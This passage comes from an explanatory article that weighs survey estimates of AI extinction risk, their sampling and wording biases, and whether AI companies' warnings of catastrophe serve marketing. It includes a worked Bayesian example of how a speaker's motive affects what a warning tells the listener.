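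Larger surveys have similar limits. In an earlier FRI tournament, experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters at 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The choice of experts may have raised their average. Wording can matter even more. The public's median estimate of existential risk was 5 per cent with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

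In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts typically see "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He was paraphrasing, and he left out the date by which this would happen. Only 17 per cent of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2022 survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The surveys are good evidence that concern is common among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because researchers' knowledge of how to build a language model does not give them a track record of predicting events like a takeover.

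### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some sceptics set the numbers aside and ask who benefits from them. An October 2026 column on ITWeb argues that companies that promise extraordinary machines can present themselves as the only ones able to say how to govern them. It says these companies first asked for money by promising that AI would cure every disease, and now also cite its dangers as a reason to fund them. Others fear that the resulting rules would favour large companies over small ones. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) suggests that executives care more about the value of their companies before a stock market flotation than about humanity. It dismisses a rebellion by conscious machines as science fiction, but says that it would be dishonest to put the risk of enormous damage at zero.

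An AI company that warns its product might cause a catastrophe could be marketing it, because the warning also suggests to investors that the product is extremely powerful. The usual reply, which Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* takes from MIT Technology Review, is that this is a strange way to sell a product to customers. That reply doesn't address investors, but the examples on ITWeb also count against the marketing explanation, because they describe companies that made money by playing dangers down. Tobacco companies worked to weaken public health measures, and a large oil company made public statements that contradicted its own climate projections.

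A motive can make a warning less informative without making it false. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous, and you expect a company to warn of danger 90 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't, because warnings attract investors. When the warning comes, your estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. If the company would warn just as often either way, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall only if you think companies are more likely to warn when AI is safe.

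A speaker's motives matter most when others can't check the claim. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication or Tarsney's proofs without knowing who paid for them, but outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's experiments on an unreleased model. Some of the warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, mention an Anthropic researcher who left the industry in September because he feared that people wouldn't be able to control the machines it was building.

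Bias can also arise without a financial motive. Carlsmith warned readers that he worked for an organisation concerned about existential risk and that most of the people he discussed the risk with were also worried. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why flying frightens them more than driving. We know from crash statistics that flying is safer.
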